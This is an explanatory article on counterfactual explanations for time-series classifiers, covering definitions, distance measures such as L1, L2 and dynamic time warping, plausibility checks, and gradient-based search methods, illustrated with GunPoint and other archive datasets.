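# Counterfactual explanations for time-series classifiers: minimal changes, decision boundaries and computational cost

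## What is a counterfactual explanation of a time-series classifier?

A counterfactual explanation of a time-series classifier is an altered copy of an input series, changed as little as possible, that the classifier puts in a different class. It is a technique in explainable AI, the branch of machine learning that tries to make the outputs of opaque models understandable. Suppose a classifier labels a recording of a patient's heartbeat as abnormal. The counterfactual is a very similar recording, perhaps with one stretch reshaped, that the same classifier labels as normal. A cardiologist can overlay the two recordings to see a change that would have been enough to alter the label.

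### Series, channels and classifiers

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, usually taken at equal intervals. A univariate series records one quantity, and a multivariate series records several at once, each of which is called a channel. *The UEA multivariate time series classification archive, 2018* (Bagnall, Dau and colleagues, 2018) describes NATOPS, a multivariate dataset of the arm signals used to direct aircraft. Sensors on the signaller's hands, elbows, wrists and thumbs track eight locations in three dimensions, which gives 24 channels. Each series lasts 51 time steps, so one signal consists of 24 × 51 = 1,224 numbers, or feature points.

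A classifier is a function from such a series to a list of probabilities. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning on Multivariate Time Series Data*, Ates, Aksar and colleagues (2020) write it as $f: \mathbb{R}^{m \times t} \to \mathbb{R}^k$, where the input has $m$ channels of $t$ time steps and the output has one probability for each of $k$ classes. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability. The function $f$ can be a deep neural network, a forest of decision trees or anything else.

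### The definition

Take a series $x$ with predicted class $y$. A counterfactual is a series $x'$ of the same dimensions that lies close to $x$ and has a different predicted class $y'$. Schlegel and Seidl (2026), in *What-If Explanations Over Time*, a survey of the field, give essentially this definition. As an optimisation problem it reads

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_j f_j(x') = y'$$

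where $d$ is some measure of distance between two series. A candidate that meets the constraint is valid, and its closeness to $x$ is its proximity. With two classes there is only one possible $y'$. With more, somebody has to choose the target class. Kan, Rezaei and Liu (2025), in *Benchmarking Counterfactual Interpretability in Deep Learning Models for Time Series Classification*, took the class to which the classifier gave the second-highest probability.

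Researchers use "counterfactual" more loosely than the formula suggests. In *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning*, Li, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues (2026) define a counterfactual as $x$ plus any perturbation that produces the target label, and use a penalty during training to encourage small perturbations. Most methods likewise return a valid series reasonably close to $x$, without proving that no closer one exists.

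The definition concerns only the classifier. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) state in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* that their version requires no causal knowledge. Changing a heartbeat recording until the classifier outputs "normal" therefore gives no evidence about how to make the patient well. If the classifier relies on a quirk of the recording equipment, the counterfactual may consist of a change to that quirk. This is useful for debugging the classifier but can mislead someone who wants advice. Schlegel and Seidl note that counterfactuals meant as recommendations have to meet further requirements, such as being feasible for the person concerned.

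### The decision boundary

Every possible time series can be treated as a point in a space where similar series lie near one another. The classifier assigns a class to each point, and the decision boundary is where the class changes. Any point with a different class from the series $x$ is a valid counterfactual. The smallest change is the shortest step from $x$ across the boundary, so an ideal counterfactual lies just beyond it. With two classes, both probabilities equal one half at the boundary, so a counterfactual right next to it has a probability only slightly above one half of belonging to its new class. The space has one axis for every feature point, 1,224 of them for a NATOPS signal, so the boundary can't be drawn. However, the classifier can be run on any single point to find its class, and each counterfactual close to the boundary shows roughly where one part of it lies.

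### A running example: GunPoint

GunPoint is the usual small example in papers on time-series classification. Ratanamahatana and Keogh recorded it in 2003, and more than a thousand papers have used it, according to *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018). In each recording, a woman or a man performs one of two actions in front of a camera. In the Gun class, the actor draws a replica gun from a hip holster, points it at a target for about a second, puts it back and lets the hand drop to the side. In the Point class, the actor makes the same movements with an empty hand, pointing with the index finger. Each series is the horizontal position of the hand over 150 time steps, and there are 50 series for training and 150 for testing. The dataset omits the vertical position because, according to *Deep learning for time series classification* (2018), it was strongly correlated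 with the horizontal position.

The archive rescales each series to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so the values are not in centimetres and do not depend on how close the actor stood to the camera or how high their heels were.

The two classes look much alike when plotted: a low stretch, a rise, a plateau while the actor aims, a fall and another low stretch. They differ near the start and end. *Interpretable Time Series Classification using Linear Models and Multi-resolution Multi-domain Symbolic Representations* (2020) describes a small bump near the start of a Gun series, where the hand draws the weapon, and a small dip near the end of a Point series, where the hand swings past the point at which a holster would have stopped it.

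Suppose a classifier labels a series Point. A good counterfactual would be a copy of that series that the classifier labels Gun, in which the plateau is unchanged, a bump appears before the hand goes up, and perhaps the dip at the end fills in. *Explainable time series tweaking via irreversible and reversible temporal transformations* (Karlsson, Rebane and colleagues, 2018) shows a very similar example, in which changes to two short segments turn a finger-point into a gun-draw. If the change were on the plateau instead, we would suspect that the classifier relies on something incidental, such as how steadily a particular actor holds an arm.

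### How this differs from a saliency map

The older way to explain such a prediction is a saliency map, which gives each time step a weight for how much it matters to the output. People usually draw the weights as colour along the curve. *Deep learning for time series classification* includes these maps for two convolutional networks trained on GunPoint. The flat plateau gets almost no weight, and in some series the part where the actor lowers the arm gets a lot of weight.

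A saliency map shows which stretch of the series is important, but not why. Strong colour at the start of a Point series could mean that the bump is missing, the hand rises too early or the curve is too smooth. A counterfactual narrows this down by giving specific replacement values that change the output to Gun. Anyone with access to the classifier can easily check it by feeding in the altered series and looking at the label. The advantage over saliency maps grows with the number of channels. Ates and colleagues worked with monitoring data from a supercomputer, where a single sample holds 199 metrics, and they argue that saliency maps are no longer simple when there are hundreds or thousands of series.

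Counterfactuals have the opposite weakness, because each one gives only part of the explanation. Wachter and colleagues point out that a variable that stays the same in a counterfactual may still have influenced the decision. If adding the bump is enough to change the classification from Point to Gun, we still don't know whether filling in the dip would also have been enough, whereas a saliency map at least covers all 150 steps. Some methods combine the two techniques by using a saliency map to decide where to make the edit.

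### The nearest unlike neighbour

One counterfactual that takes little computation to find is the nearest unlike neighbour, the closest series in the training data that belongs to a different class. For the Point series above, this is the closest of the Gun series among the 50 training examples. If the classifier labels that neighbour Gun, it satisfies the validity condition. It is also realistic, because it records a movement an actor made.

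A counterfactual must change the class that the classifier predicts, which can differ from the class in the dataset. For a series classified as Point, a Gun series that the classifier also mistakes for Point is not a counterfactual. Ates and colleagues therefore search only among training series that the classifier labels correctly. This guarantees that their method has a solution, because in the worst case it can replace every channel of the original series with the neighbour's.

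The neighbour is a crude explanation. It is a separate gesture, so it will differ from the original at nearly every time step, in the timing of the rise and the build of the actor as well as in the bump, and a reader cannot tell which difference mattered to the classifier. But if the neighbour is correctly labelled, its distance from the original is an upper bound on the smallest change that reaches the target class. In *Instance-based Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification*, Delaney, Greene and Keane (2020) divide the distance between a series and its counterfactual by the distance between the series and its nearest unlike neighbour. A result below one means the counterfactual is closer to the series than that neighbour is.

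The neighbour also gives a direction to search, along the blend $(1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,x_{\text{NUN}}$, where $x_{\text{NUN}}$ is the neighbour and $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. The predicted class is Point at one end and Gun at the other, so the blend crosses the decision boundary somewhere in between, closer to $x$ than the neighbour is. However, Li and colleagues warn that when the neighbour's movements are shifted in time relative to the original, mixing the two can produce an implausible series even though the label flips.

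### Why the order of time matters

In a table of loan applicants, you can raise an applicant's income without changing their age and still have a possible applicant. Values in a time series are harder to change in isolation because neighbouring values depend on each other. In *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning*, Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues (2026) identify this dependence as the difference between a series and an ordinary list of features. Schlegel and Seidl conclude from it that a change at one time step may require matching changes at others.

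GunPoint illustrates the problem. In 2018, Dau and colleagues had the same two actors repeat the gestures, filming at 30 frames per second for five seconds, or 150 frames. Raising one value in the middle of the plateau would mean that the hand jumped sideways and returned within a fifteenth of a second, which no actor does. The classifier was not trained on any such series, however, and its output may well change.

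Such errors occur in practice. Delaney and colleagues found erratic spikes in heartbeat counterfactuals from a method that treats the time steps as independent. Kan and colleagues describe a GunPoint case study in which an evolutionary search added a small bump to the falling edge of the curve. No training series contained such a bump, and they thought an actor was unlikely to jerk the hand and immediately return it. Wachter and colleagues had already raised the problem for images, where changes too small for a person to notice can flip a classifier's prediction. They concluded that coming from a "possible world" matters at least as much for a counterfactual as being close to the original. *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* (2026) makes the usefulness of a time-series counterfactual depend on its temporal coherence.

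### The UCR and UEA archives

Most tests of counterfactual methods use datasets from two public collections. The UCR (University of California, Riverside) archive holds univariate series. It started in 2002 with 16 datasets, gained GunPoint later, and has had 128 since 2018. The UEA (University of East Anglia) archive started in 2018 with 30 multivariate datasets, including NATOPS. In March 2026, Middlehurst and colleagues expanded it to 133 problems and renamed it the Multiverse archive, so "UEA" in the counterfactual literature nearly always means the original 30.

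Few studies use more than a small part of the archive. Kan and colleagues observed that counterfactual papers typically use five to ten datasets and a single classifier. Delaney and colleagues used five datasets, and Li and colleagues (November 2026) used 13, four of which are versions of GunPoint. To show how misleading a selection can be, Dau and colleagues deleted the first quarter of every series before comparing it with others. This gave better results on all 20 datasets in a hand-picked table, but it failed to cut the error by even 1% on 66 of the 85 datasets then in the archive.

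There are also doubts about the datasets. Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026), in *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, traced all 128 UCR datasets to their origins and counted only 38 as real classification tasks on data recorded over time. In another 49, the horizontal axis represents something other than time, such as the wavelength of a spectrum or the position along an object's outline. They class GunPoint as a toy task, staged by the archive's own curators. It is also easy, since at least one algorithm had reached 100% accuracy on it by 2018. GunPoint is useful for illustration because a reader can judge by eye whether a counterfactual looks like a human movement, but it is weak evidence that a method would work in a hospital.

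Swelam and colleagues also cite a finding that complicates the argument about time order. Zhang and colleagues applied one fixed shuffle of the time steps to every series, and accuracy barely changed on roughly a third of 112 UCR datasets. High accuracy on those datasets does not depend on the local order of the values. The need for temporal coherence therefore comes from the data and from the people who have to read the explanation, and a classifier may not depend on it.

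### Where the idea came from

Wachter and colleagues introduced counterfactual explanations to machine learning in 2017 with tabular data in mind. Their opening example is a person who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000, and their experiments used law-school grades and a diabetes database. In 2018, Karlsson and colleagues extended the problem to time series under the name "explainable time series tweaking", for classifiers built from shapelets, which are short stretches of a series whose shape is typical of one class. In 2020, Ates and colleagues replaced whole channels of a multivariate series with channels from a real series of the target class, and Delaney and colleagues introduced Native Guide, which copied a single stretch from the nearest unlike neighbour.

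## What counts as a minimal change to a time series?

A counterfactual should be the valid series $x'$ with the smallest distance $d(x, x')$ from the original, but this definition does not specify $d$. A change that is small under one distance can be large under another, so the choice of $d$ partly determines what the explanation looks like.

### Four ways to add up the differences

The most common distances come from work on tabular data. Each combines the differences $\delta_i = x'_i - x_i$ between the counterfactual $x'$ and the original $x$, one for each value in the series, into a single number. For example, these distances can be used to compare two edits to the original series (0, 0, 0, 0), one that raises a single value by 1 and another that raises every value by 0.5.

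| Distance | Formula | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | $\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\delta_i \neq 0]$ | 1 | 4 | Changing few values, by any amount |
| L1 | $\sum_i \lvert\delta_i\rvert$ | 1 | 2 | A small total change |
| L2 | $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$ | 1 | 1 | Avoiding large individual changes |
| L-infinity | $\max_i \lvert\delta_i\rvert$ | 1 | 0.5 | A small largest change |

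If both edits flip the classifier's output, the single spike is the better counterfactual under L0 and L1, the uniform rise is better under L-infinity, and the two tie under L2.

Kan and colleagues observed that L1 and L2 usually show similar patterns in practice. However, spreading a total rise of 1 evenly over the four steps leaves L1 at 1 but lowers L2 to 0.5, so minimising L2 favours small changes to many values. Schlegel and Seidl report that unconstrained optimisation may alter over 70% of the time steps by very small amounts. L0 counts each of these as a full change, so some researchers ignore differences too small to see on a plot.

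L-infinity is useful for detecting spikes. In a comparison by Delaney and colleagues, counterfactuals from the method of Wachter and colleagues were closer to the original series than its nearest unlike neighbour under L1 and L2, but further away under L-infinity, probably because of erratic spikes.

"Sparsity" means different things in different papers. *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* reports L1 as sparsity, while Refoyo and Luengo (2025), in *Multi-SpaCE*, use the word for L0 divided by the number of feature points.

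All four distances also assume that a change of 1 means the same thing everywhere. If one channel is in volts and another in degrees, the one with the larger numbers can dominate. Wachter and colleagues dealt with this by dividing each absolute difference by the median absolute deviation of that feature, a measure of how much it normally varies:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_i \frac{\lvert x'_i - x_i \rvert}{\mathrm{MAD}_i}$$

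Applied to a time series, this makes changes expensive at time steps where the training series nearly coincide.

Another weakness, specific to time series, is that the L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity distances don't depend on the order of the time steps. The edits (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0) are equally far from the flat series under each distance, though the first is one block and the second is two separate spikes. Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent*, object that such distances don't reflect whether two series have a similar periodicity or amplitude.

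### Dynamic time warping

Dynamic time warping (DTW) stretches two series in time before comparing them, so that a peak in one can line up with a later peak in the other. To compute it, draw a grid with the steps of $x$ down the side and the steps of $x'$ along the top, and write the squared difference $(x_i - x'_j)^2$ in each cell. A path $P$ runs from the cell for the two first steps to the cell for the two last steps, moving only right, down or diagonally. DTW is the total of the cells on the cheapest path:

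$$\mathrm{DTW}(x, x') = \min_{P} \sum_{(i,j) \in P} (x_i - x'_j)^2$$

Some versions take the square root. There are too many paths to try one by one, but dynamic programming finds the path with the lowest total in time proportional to the number of cells, which is 22,500 for two GunPoint series.

Suppose a counterfactual moves a spike by one step, from (0, 1, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1, 0). The two series differ by 1 at two positions, so the L2 distance between them is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Deleting the spike would give an L2 distance of only 1, so by this measure removing a spike is a smaller change than moving it one step. The DTW distance for the move is 0, because the path matches the first zero of the original with the first two zeros of the new series, the spike with the spike, and the last two zeros of the original with the last zero of the new series.

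The same flexibility hides changes in duration. DTW also gives a distance of zero between (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), even though the spike lasts twice as long in the second series.

Whether a shift in time should count as a change depends on what the time axis means. In GunPoint, an actor who raises the hand a tenth of a second later has made the same gesture. Schlegel and Seidl argue for including DTW in evaluations because a small shift may not matter and should add less to the measured distance than a change of structure. *Diverse Counterfactual Explanations for Anomaly Detection in Time Series* (2022) also measures closeness with DTW, because it generally suits time series better than L2.

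Chinatown, another UCR dataset, is a counterexample. It contains hourly pedestrian counts from Melbourne, classed as weekday or weekend. Moving a crowd from the afternoon to 1 a.m. could give a DTW distance close to zero, but late-night crowds help distinguish weekends from weekdays. If the classifier's output depends on exact timing, a pure shift can flip the class at a DTW distance of zero, and the counterfactual is then indistinguishable from the original under DTW. Limiting how far the path may stray from the diagonal reduces the problem, but requires choosing a limit.

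The choice of distance measure sometimes makes little difference. Chukwu and colleagues scored four methods on ECG200, a set of heartbeat recordings, and L1 and DTW gave consistent results, possibly because each series holds a single heartbeat, which leaves little room for shifts in time.

### Counting segments and channels

Another way to judge the size of an edit is to count the separate places where it occurs. For tabular data, Keane and Smyth suggested on psychological grounds that a good counterfactual changes at most two features. Delaney and colleagues considered this rule unworkable for time series because a series has so many values, and proposed that a good counterfactual should instead change a single contiguous stretch.

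To count stretches, let $M_{c,i}$ be 1 if the edit changes channel $c$ at time step $i$ and 0 if it does not, with $M_{c,0} = 0$. For $m$ channels of $t$ steps, the segment count is the number of places where an edited stretch begins:

$$N_{\text{seg}} = \sum_{c=1}^{m} \sum_{i=1}^{t} \mathbf{1}[M_{c,i-1} = 0 \text{ and } M_{c,i} = 1]$$

Refoyo and Luengo use this count, except that they treat the first time step differently. The count is one for (1, 1, 0, 0) and two for (1, 0, 1, 0), two edits that the L distances could not distinguish. However, it ignores length, so replacing an entire univariate series also counts as one segment. TSCFEval, an evaluation toolkit that Zamith Santos and colleagues released in 2026, therefore reports both the number and the length of the edited segments.

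The channel count is the number of channels changed. Ates and colleagues minimise it by swapping whole channels and penalising each swap. In a NATOPS signal, which has 24 channels of 51 steps, swapping one channel changes up to 51 feature points, while editing the same ten steps in five channels changes 50. The two edits are almost equal under L0, but their channel counts are one and five. An engineer looking for a faulty sensor would probably prefer the first edit, while a person studying a brief movement might prefer the second.

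The number of changed segments is a poor measure of how small a change is when the difference between classes isn't confined to one stretch of the series. In the Earthquakes dataset, an example from Kan and colleagues, isolated peaks are separated by zeros, so a sensible edit may have to change several separate points. In FordA, a set of engine recordings, the classes differ in frequency, which can't be changed without altering nearly the whole signal. *ConceptCF* (2026) instead defines sparsity as the fraction of "meaningful" units that change, which leaves the difficulty of deciding what counts as a meaningful unit.

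### Measuring plausibility

The measures so far compare $x'$ only with $x$. Plausibility measures compare $x'$ with other series in the data, and most use an outlier detector, an algorithm that learns what the training series look like and scores how unusual a new series is.

An Isolation Forest splits the training series at random values of randomly chosen time steps until each series is isolated or the tree reaches a depth limit. An unusual series tends to be isolated after a few splits, so a short average path through the trees indicates an outlier. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026) trains a separate forest for each target class, so a candidate must look normal for its target class. But each split uses a single time step, so the forest is weak at detecting unusual combinations of ordinary values. On the heartbeat dataset TwoLeadECG, *Towards plausibility in time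 series counterfactual explanations* reports that a forest classified 88% of one method's counterfactuals as normal, although their average DTW distance to real target-class series was almost 19 times another method's.

The Local Outlier Factor (LOF) compares how crowded the space is around $x'$ with how crowded it is around its $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$\mathrm{LOF}_k(x') = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{z \in N_k(x')} \frac{\mathrm{lrd}_k(z)}{\mathrm{lrd}_k(x')}$$

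Here $N_k(x')$ is the set of neighbours and lrd is the local density, roughly the inverse of the average distance to nearby series. An LOF near 1 is normal, and *TriShGAN* (2025) treats anything above 1 as an outlier. LOF has the same faults as the distance measure it uses. Under L2, a realistic series can look isolated because it is shifted in time, while a one-step spike may add too little distance to raise the LOF noticeably.

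A One-Class SVM (support vector machine) draws a boundary around the bulk of the training data and treats whatever falls outside as an outlier, so its results depend on how tightly the boundary fits. Delaney and colleagues applied it to the raw series and to their matrix profiles, which record how far each short stretch is from its closest match. For one set of GunPoint counterfactuals, the share of outliers ranged from 18% with the SVM on raw values to 57% with the SVM on matrix profiles, with LOF at 19% and an Isolation Forest at 23%.

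An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a series and then rebuilds it. If $g(x')$ is the rebuilt series, the reconstruction error is $\lVert x' - g(x') \rVert_2$, and a large error suggests that $x'$ has features that were absent from the training data. Refoyo and Luengo penalise only the increase in this error from $x$ to $x'$, so that a counterfactual is not penalised for error already present in the original. Autoencoders can rebuild some unrealistic series with little error, and Kan and colleagues note that autoencoders need careful tuning on small datasets.

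For these reasons, Kan and colleagues measure distance inside the classifier. They take its last-layer representation $r$ of the counterfactual and compute the average squared distance to the five nearest training representations:

$$D(r) = \frac{1}{5} \sum_{j \in N_5(r)} \lVert r - r_j \rVert^2$$

They divide $D(r)$ by its average over the training series, so a result near 1 means that the counterfactual is about as close to the data as a typical real series is. But the representation keeps only what the classifier uses, so a flaw that the classifier ignores may not affect the score, even if a person would notice it at once. A different classifier can also give a different score.

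Simpler checks have narrower weaknesses. *IMFACT* (2026) measures how many values stay within the range of the target class, but a jagged series can pass this check. It also compares how strongly neighbouring values are correlated in $x$ and $x'$, which detects jaggedness but could penalise a correct counterfactual if the target class is rougher. The average DTW distance to the nearest target-class series takes shape into account, but works less well when a class contains several distinct patterns.

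### Why closeness and realism conflict

Training data determine the decision boundary mainly where there are real series on both sides. A space with 150 or 1,224 dimensions is mostly empty, so the shortest step from $x$ across the boundary can easily end in a region where the data do little to determine the boundary's position. In a GunPoint example from Kan and colleagues, the method of Wachter and colleagues changed the predicted class by adding a zigzag to the falling edge of the curve. Only two points changed visibly, and the L1 and L2 distances were small. But no training series had a jagged falling edge, and the counterfactual was far from the training data in the classifier's representation.

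A realistic change usually has to be larger than the smallest change that flips the classifier's prediction. Turning a pointing gesture into a convincing gun-draw, for example, requires adding a bump that lasts many time steps and joins the original series smoothly at both ends, and each altered value adds to the distance from the original.

*Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* compared two methods on the Coffee dataset, which contains spectra of two kinds of coffee bean. The first pulls the counterfactual towards real target-class series, while the second, M-CELS, edits mainly the most influential time steps. Both flipped every prediction. The first method's counterfactuals were 2.7 times as far from the originals under L2, but 6.6 times as close to real target-class series under DTW. The DTW result is unsurprising, since the first method optimises a version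 of that measure. The Isolation Forest is a more independent check, and it classed all of the first method's counterfactuals as inliers, but only 64% of those from M-CELS. Li and colleagues found a similar trade-off across 13 datasets.

Closeness and realism don't conflict in every comparison. On ten multivariate datasets, Refoyo and Luengo's method had the best average rank for L2 distance and also the best plausibility under two of three detectors. A poor counterfactual can be both distant and unrealistic, so a method can improve on both at once. When it can no longer do that, it has to give up some of one to gain more of the other.

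Researchers can handle the conflict by adding limits to the optimisation problem. If $o(x')$ is an outlier score, the problem becomes

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_j f_j(x') = y', \quad N_{\text{seg}} \le s, \quad o(x') \le \tau$$

Many methods replace the limits $s$ and $\tau$ with weighted penalties, and the weights set how much closeness to give up for realism. For the same Point series and classifier, minimizing L2 distance with no limits might return a zigzag, while allowing only one segment and setting a strict $\tau$ might return the bump of a hand at a holster. Each would be the smallest change under its own distance and constraints, so "minimal" is defined only once those are chosen.

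## How do gradient methods search for the smallest change that flips the prediction?

Given a distance measure, the task is to find the closest series on the other side of the decision boundary. Trying every candidate is infeasible, since allowing just ten values at each of GunPoint's 150 time steps gives $10^{150}$ series. Gradient methods instead calculate how a tiny change in each value would affect the classifier's output, then adjust all the values slightly in the direction that most shifts the output toward a different class.

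### The loss and the search loop

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights to reduce an error on fixed data. Wachter and colleagues swapped the roles, holding the weights fixed and adjusting the input. They minimise

$$L(x') = \lambda\,\bigl(f_{y'}(x') - q\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

where $f_{y'}(x')$ is the classifier's output for the target class and $q$ is the desired output, such as a probability of 1. The first term is large while the output is far from $q$, and the second is large when $x'$ is far from the original. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much distance is worth paying for a given improvement in the output.

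In its simplest form, the search goes as follows:

1. Set $x' = x$ and choose a small $\lambda$.
2. Compute the gradient of $L$ with respect to every value in $x'$, using the same backpropagation that trains the network, and move $x'$ a small step downhill.
3. Repeat step 2 until the loss levels off. If the predicted class hasn't changed, raise $\lambda$ and carry on.
4. Stop when the class flips, or give up after a fixed number of iterations.

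The implementation that Kan and colleagues tested stopped and returned nothing if it had not found a counterfactual after 500 iterations. This happened in almost every dataset, though less often with two convolutional networks than with a simpler multilayer network.

Wachter and colleagues ran the search from several random starting points, rather than from $x$, and kept the best result. They did this because the decision boundary of a neural network is curved, so a search can settle in a local minimum, where every small step makes the loss worse even though a closer counterfactual exists elsewhere. They used the Adam optimiser, but found that any optimiser able to train the classifier worked about equally well.

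### A linear example

The effect of the distance is easiest to see with a classifier simple enough to solve by hand. Take a series of three time steps and a score $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$ with $w = (1, 2, 2)$. A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. If the current score is −3, the change $\delta = x' - x$ reaches the boundary when

$$\delta_1 + 2\delta_2 + 2\delta_3 = 3$$

Under L2, the smallest change moves straight towards the boundary, in the direction of $w$. That change is $\delta = \frac{3}{9}(1, 2, 2) = (\frac13, \frac23, \frac23)$, which has an L2 length of 1. It alters all three time steps, each in proportion to its weight.

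L1 counts a unit of change equally at every time step, so the change should go where it raises the score most, which is the second or third step, where each unit adds 2. Changing either one by 1.5 is enough, and the other two steps stay as they were. Splitting the 1.5 between the second and third steps also works and has the same L1 size. For any linear score, the smallest L2 change is $|s| / \lVert w \rVert_2$ and the smallest L1 change is $|s| / \max_i |w_i|$.

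The contrast is larger for a longer series. Suppose a linear classifier gives all 150 steps of a GunPoint series a weight of 1, apart from one step with a very slightly larger weight, and the score is again −3. The L2 answer raises every value by about 0.02, which is too small to see on a plot because GunPoint series have a standard deviation of 1. The L1 answer raises a single value by almost 3, creating a spike about three standard deviations high, and neither change resembles the movement of a hand reaching for a holster.

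The same example shows why the loop raises $\lambda$ gradually. For the three-step series, with the squared L2 distance and a target score of 1, a little past the boundary, the loss is lowest at a score of $1 - 4/(1 + 9\lambda)$. At $\lambda = 0.1$ that is −1.1, so the class hasn't changed. At $\lambda = \frac13$ the score is 0, exactly on the boundary, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is 0.6, so the series has moved further than it had to. With L1, the loss is lowest with no change at all when $\lambda$ is below $\frac{1}{16}$. If the output is a probability and the classifier is very confident, the probability curve is nearly flat around $x$, and $\lambda$ may have to be much larger before the series changes.

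### Faint changes and isolated spikes

Close to $x$, the gradient of a nonlinear network plays the same role as $w$ in a linear classifier. The loss has no term linking neighbouring time steps, so a change at step 40 adds the same penalty whether or not step 41 also changes. Wachter and colleagues pointed out that researchers were already solving almost the same problem to fool image classifiers. One such attack, DeepFool, looks for the smallest change to an image that changes its predicted class. Most of these attacks make small changes to many variables.

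Wachter and colleagues used the L1 distance, normalised by the median absolute deviation (MAD), to limit changes to a few variables. They showed the effect on a network that predicts law students' first-year grades, searching for changes that would give each student an average prediction. One student had a prior grade average of 3.7 and an entrance exam score of 48. Plain squared L2 gave an impossible grade average of −1.6 and an exam score of 45.9. It changed the grade average so much because grade averages span a much smaller range than exam scores, so changing them adds little to the distance. Dividing by each feature's spread gave 3.5 and 33.1. The normalised L1 distance left the grade average at 3.7 and changed only the exam score, to 32.4.

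In the linear example, normalising can move the change to another time step. If the three MADs are 3, 1 and 1, raising the first value by 3 adds only 1 to the distance, while raising the second by 1.5 adds 1.5. The first step is now the best place for the edit, even though its weight is the smallest. If more than half of the training series share the same value at some time step, the MAD there is 0 and the distance is undefined without some fallback. This could easily happen in a dataset of isolated peaks and zeros such as Earthquakes.

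Published descriptions of what this method does to time series differ. *IMFACT* describes changes spread over the whole series, while Delaney and colleagues found erratic spikes. The GunPoint zigzag that Kan and colleagues examined combined a visible spike with changes too small to see in the 148 values outside it. An exact L1 minimum would leave most values unchanged, but gradient steps have a finite size and tend to overshoot zero slightly in one direction and then the other, which probably explains these small changes.

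The small residual changes can affect the prediction. Kan and colleagues restored the original value wherever the change was below 0.25% of the series' range, then ran the classifier again. Counterfactuals from Wachter's method tended to lose their new class, presumably because they lie so close to the decision boundary. The zigzag visible in the plot may therefore not be enough to flip the prediction on its own.

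### Searching without gradients

Backpropagation requires access to the inside of the classifier, and the classifier has to be differentiable. A forest of decision trees isn't, and a company may offer a network only through queries. Schlegel and Seidl note that some optimisation methods then approximate the gradient from the classifier's scores. The most direct way is to raise one value by a small amount $\epsilon$ and see how the output responds:

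$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + \epsilon e_i) - f(x)}{\epsilon}$$

where $e_i$ is 1 at position $i$ and 0 elsewhere. One gradient for a GunPoint series takes 151 queries, and 500 steps take 75,500. A NATOPS signal needs 1,225 queries per step. With a decision forest, whose output changes only in jumps, a small $\epsilon$ will usually give a gradient of zero. The method also fails if the classifier returns a label without a probability.

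*Diverse Counterfactual Explanations for Anomaly Detection in Time Series* includes a gradient-free alternative for anomaly detectors, which classify short windows of a series as normal or anomalous. A separate forecasting model generates many possible continuations of the data just before the anomaly, and the method keeps those that the detector labels normal. The continuations don't depend on the anomalous window, so nothing keeps them close to it. With the NCAD detector on a set of internet companies' performance records, their average DTW distance from the original window was 32, compared with 3 for the paper's main gradient method.

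### Penalising roughness

That gradient method starts at the original window and adds a third term to the loss, which charges for every jump between neighbouring values:

$$\frac{\lambda_T}{m(t-1)} \sum_{c=1}^{m} \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \lvert x'_{c,i+1} - x'_{c,i} \rvert$$

The distance is a weighted mix of L1 and L2. The method penalises the anomaly score itself instead of the squared gap, so the search continues after the window is first classified as normal. It runs for 1,000 gradient steps, collects the valid windows it finds along the way, and returns up to 100 of them.

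Suppose the original series in the linear example is flat, and we add $\mu$ times the sum of the jumps to the L1 distance. Any positive $\mu$ breaks the tie between the second and third steps, replacing a spike at one of them with a block that raises both by 0.75. Once $\mu$ exceeds 0.4, the best edit raises all three values by 0.6.

The penalty has little influence on the shape of the block. A bump of a given height receives the same penalty whether its sides are steep or sloping, because the upward steps add up to the same total either way. The penalty also relies on the assumption that normal series are smoother than anomalous ones. This is reasonable for removing a glitch from server data, but a Gun series has a bump that a Point series lacks, and a strong penalty would work against adding it.

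The experiments suggest that smoother windows are not necessarily more realistic. With the NCAD detector on a set of Yahoo series, the forecaster's continuations were rougher than the gradient method's windows (3.4 against 2.3 on the sum of jumps) but closer to a typical forecast (0.27 against 0.78 in DTW distance). The forecaster has an advantage on the second measure because it also supplied the typical forecast. The gradient method found no valid window for 17% of the Yahoo anomalies that NCAD detected, and for 26% with the USAD detector.

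### Pulling towards a class average

*On the Mining of Time Series Data Counterfactual Explanations using Barycenters* (Filali Boubrahimi and Hamdi, 2022) introduced TimeX, which uses information about the target class that a smoothness penalty lacks. TimeX keeps Wachter's squared gap and L1 distance, and adds a penalty $\theta \lVert x' - \bar{x}_{y'} \rVert$ on the distance between the counterfactual $x'$ and an average series $\bar{x}_{y'}$ of the target class.

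TimeX uses dynamic barycentre averaging, which aligns the series with DTW before averaging them. An ordinary average would be a poor guide because it can look unlike any of the series. For example, the ordinary average of (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) is (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0), a low, wide bump, while dynamic barycentre averaging keeps a single spike of full height.

TimeX also limits where the change can go. As Sanz Rodríguez (2024) describes in *Subsequence-based counterfactual explanations for time series*, a saliency map picks out the most important segment, which at first covers 1% of the series, and the optimiser reshapes only that segment. If the class doesn't flip, the method widens the segment and tries again.

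When Sanz Rodríguez reimplemented TimeX for a bachelor's thesis, only 17% of its attempts succeeded on CBF, a synthetic dataset of cylinder, bell and funnel shapes. The edits covered all 128 time steps on average, so the segment had evidently kept widening until it covered the whole series. One student's reimplementation is weak evidence against the original method. But a single class average is a doubtful target when the class contains several distinct patterns, because the average may look like none of them.

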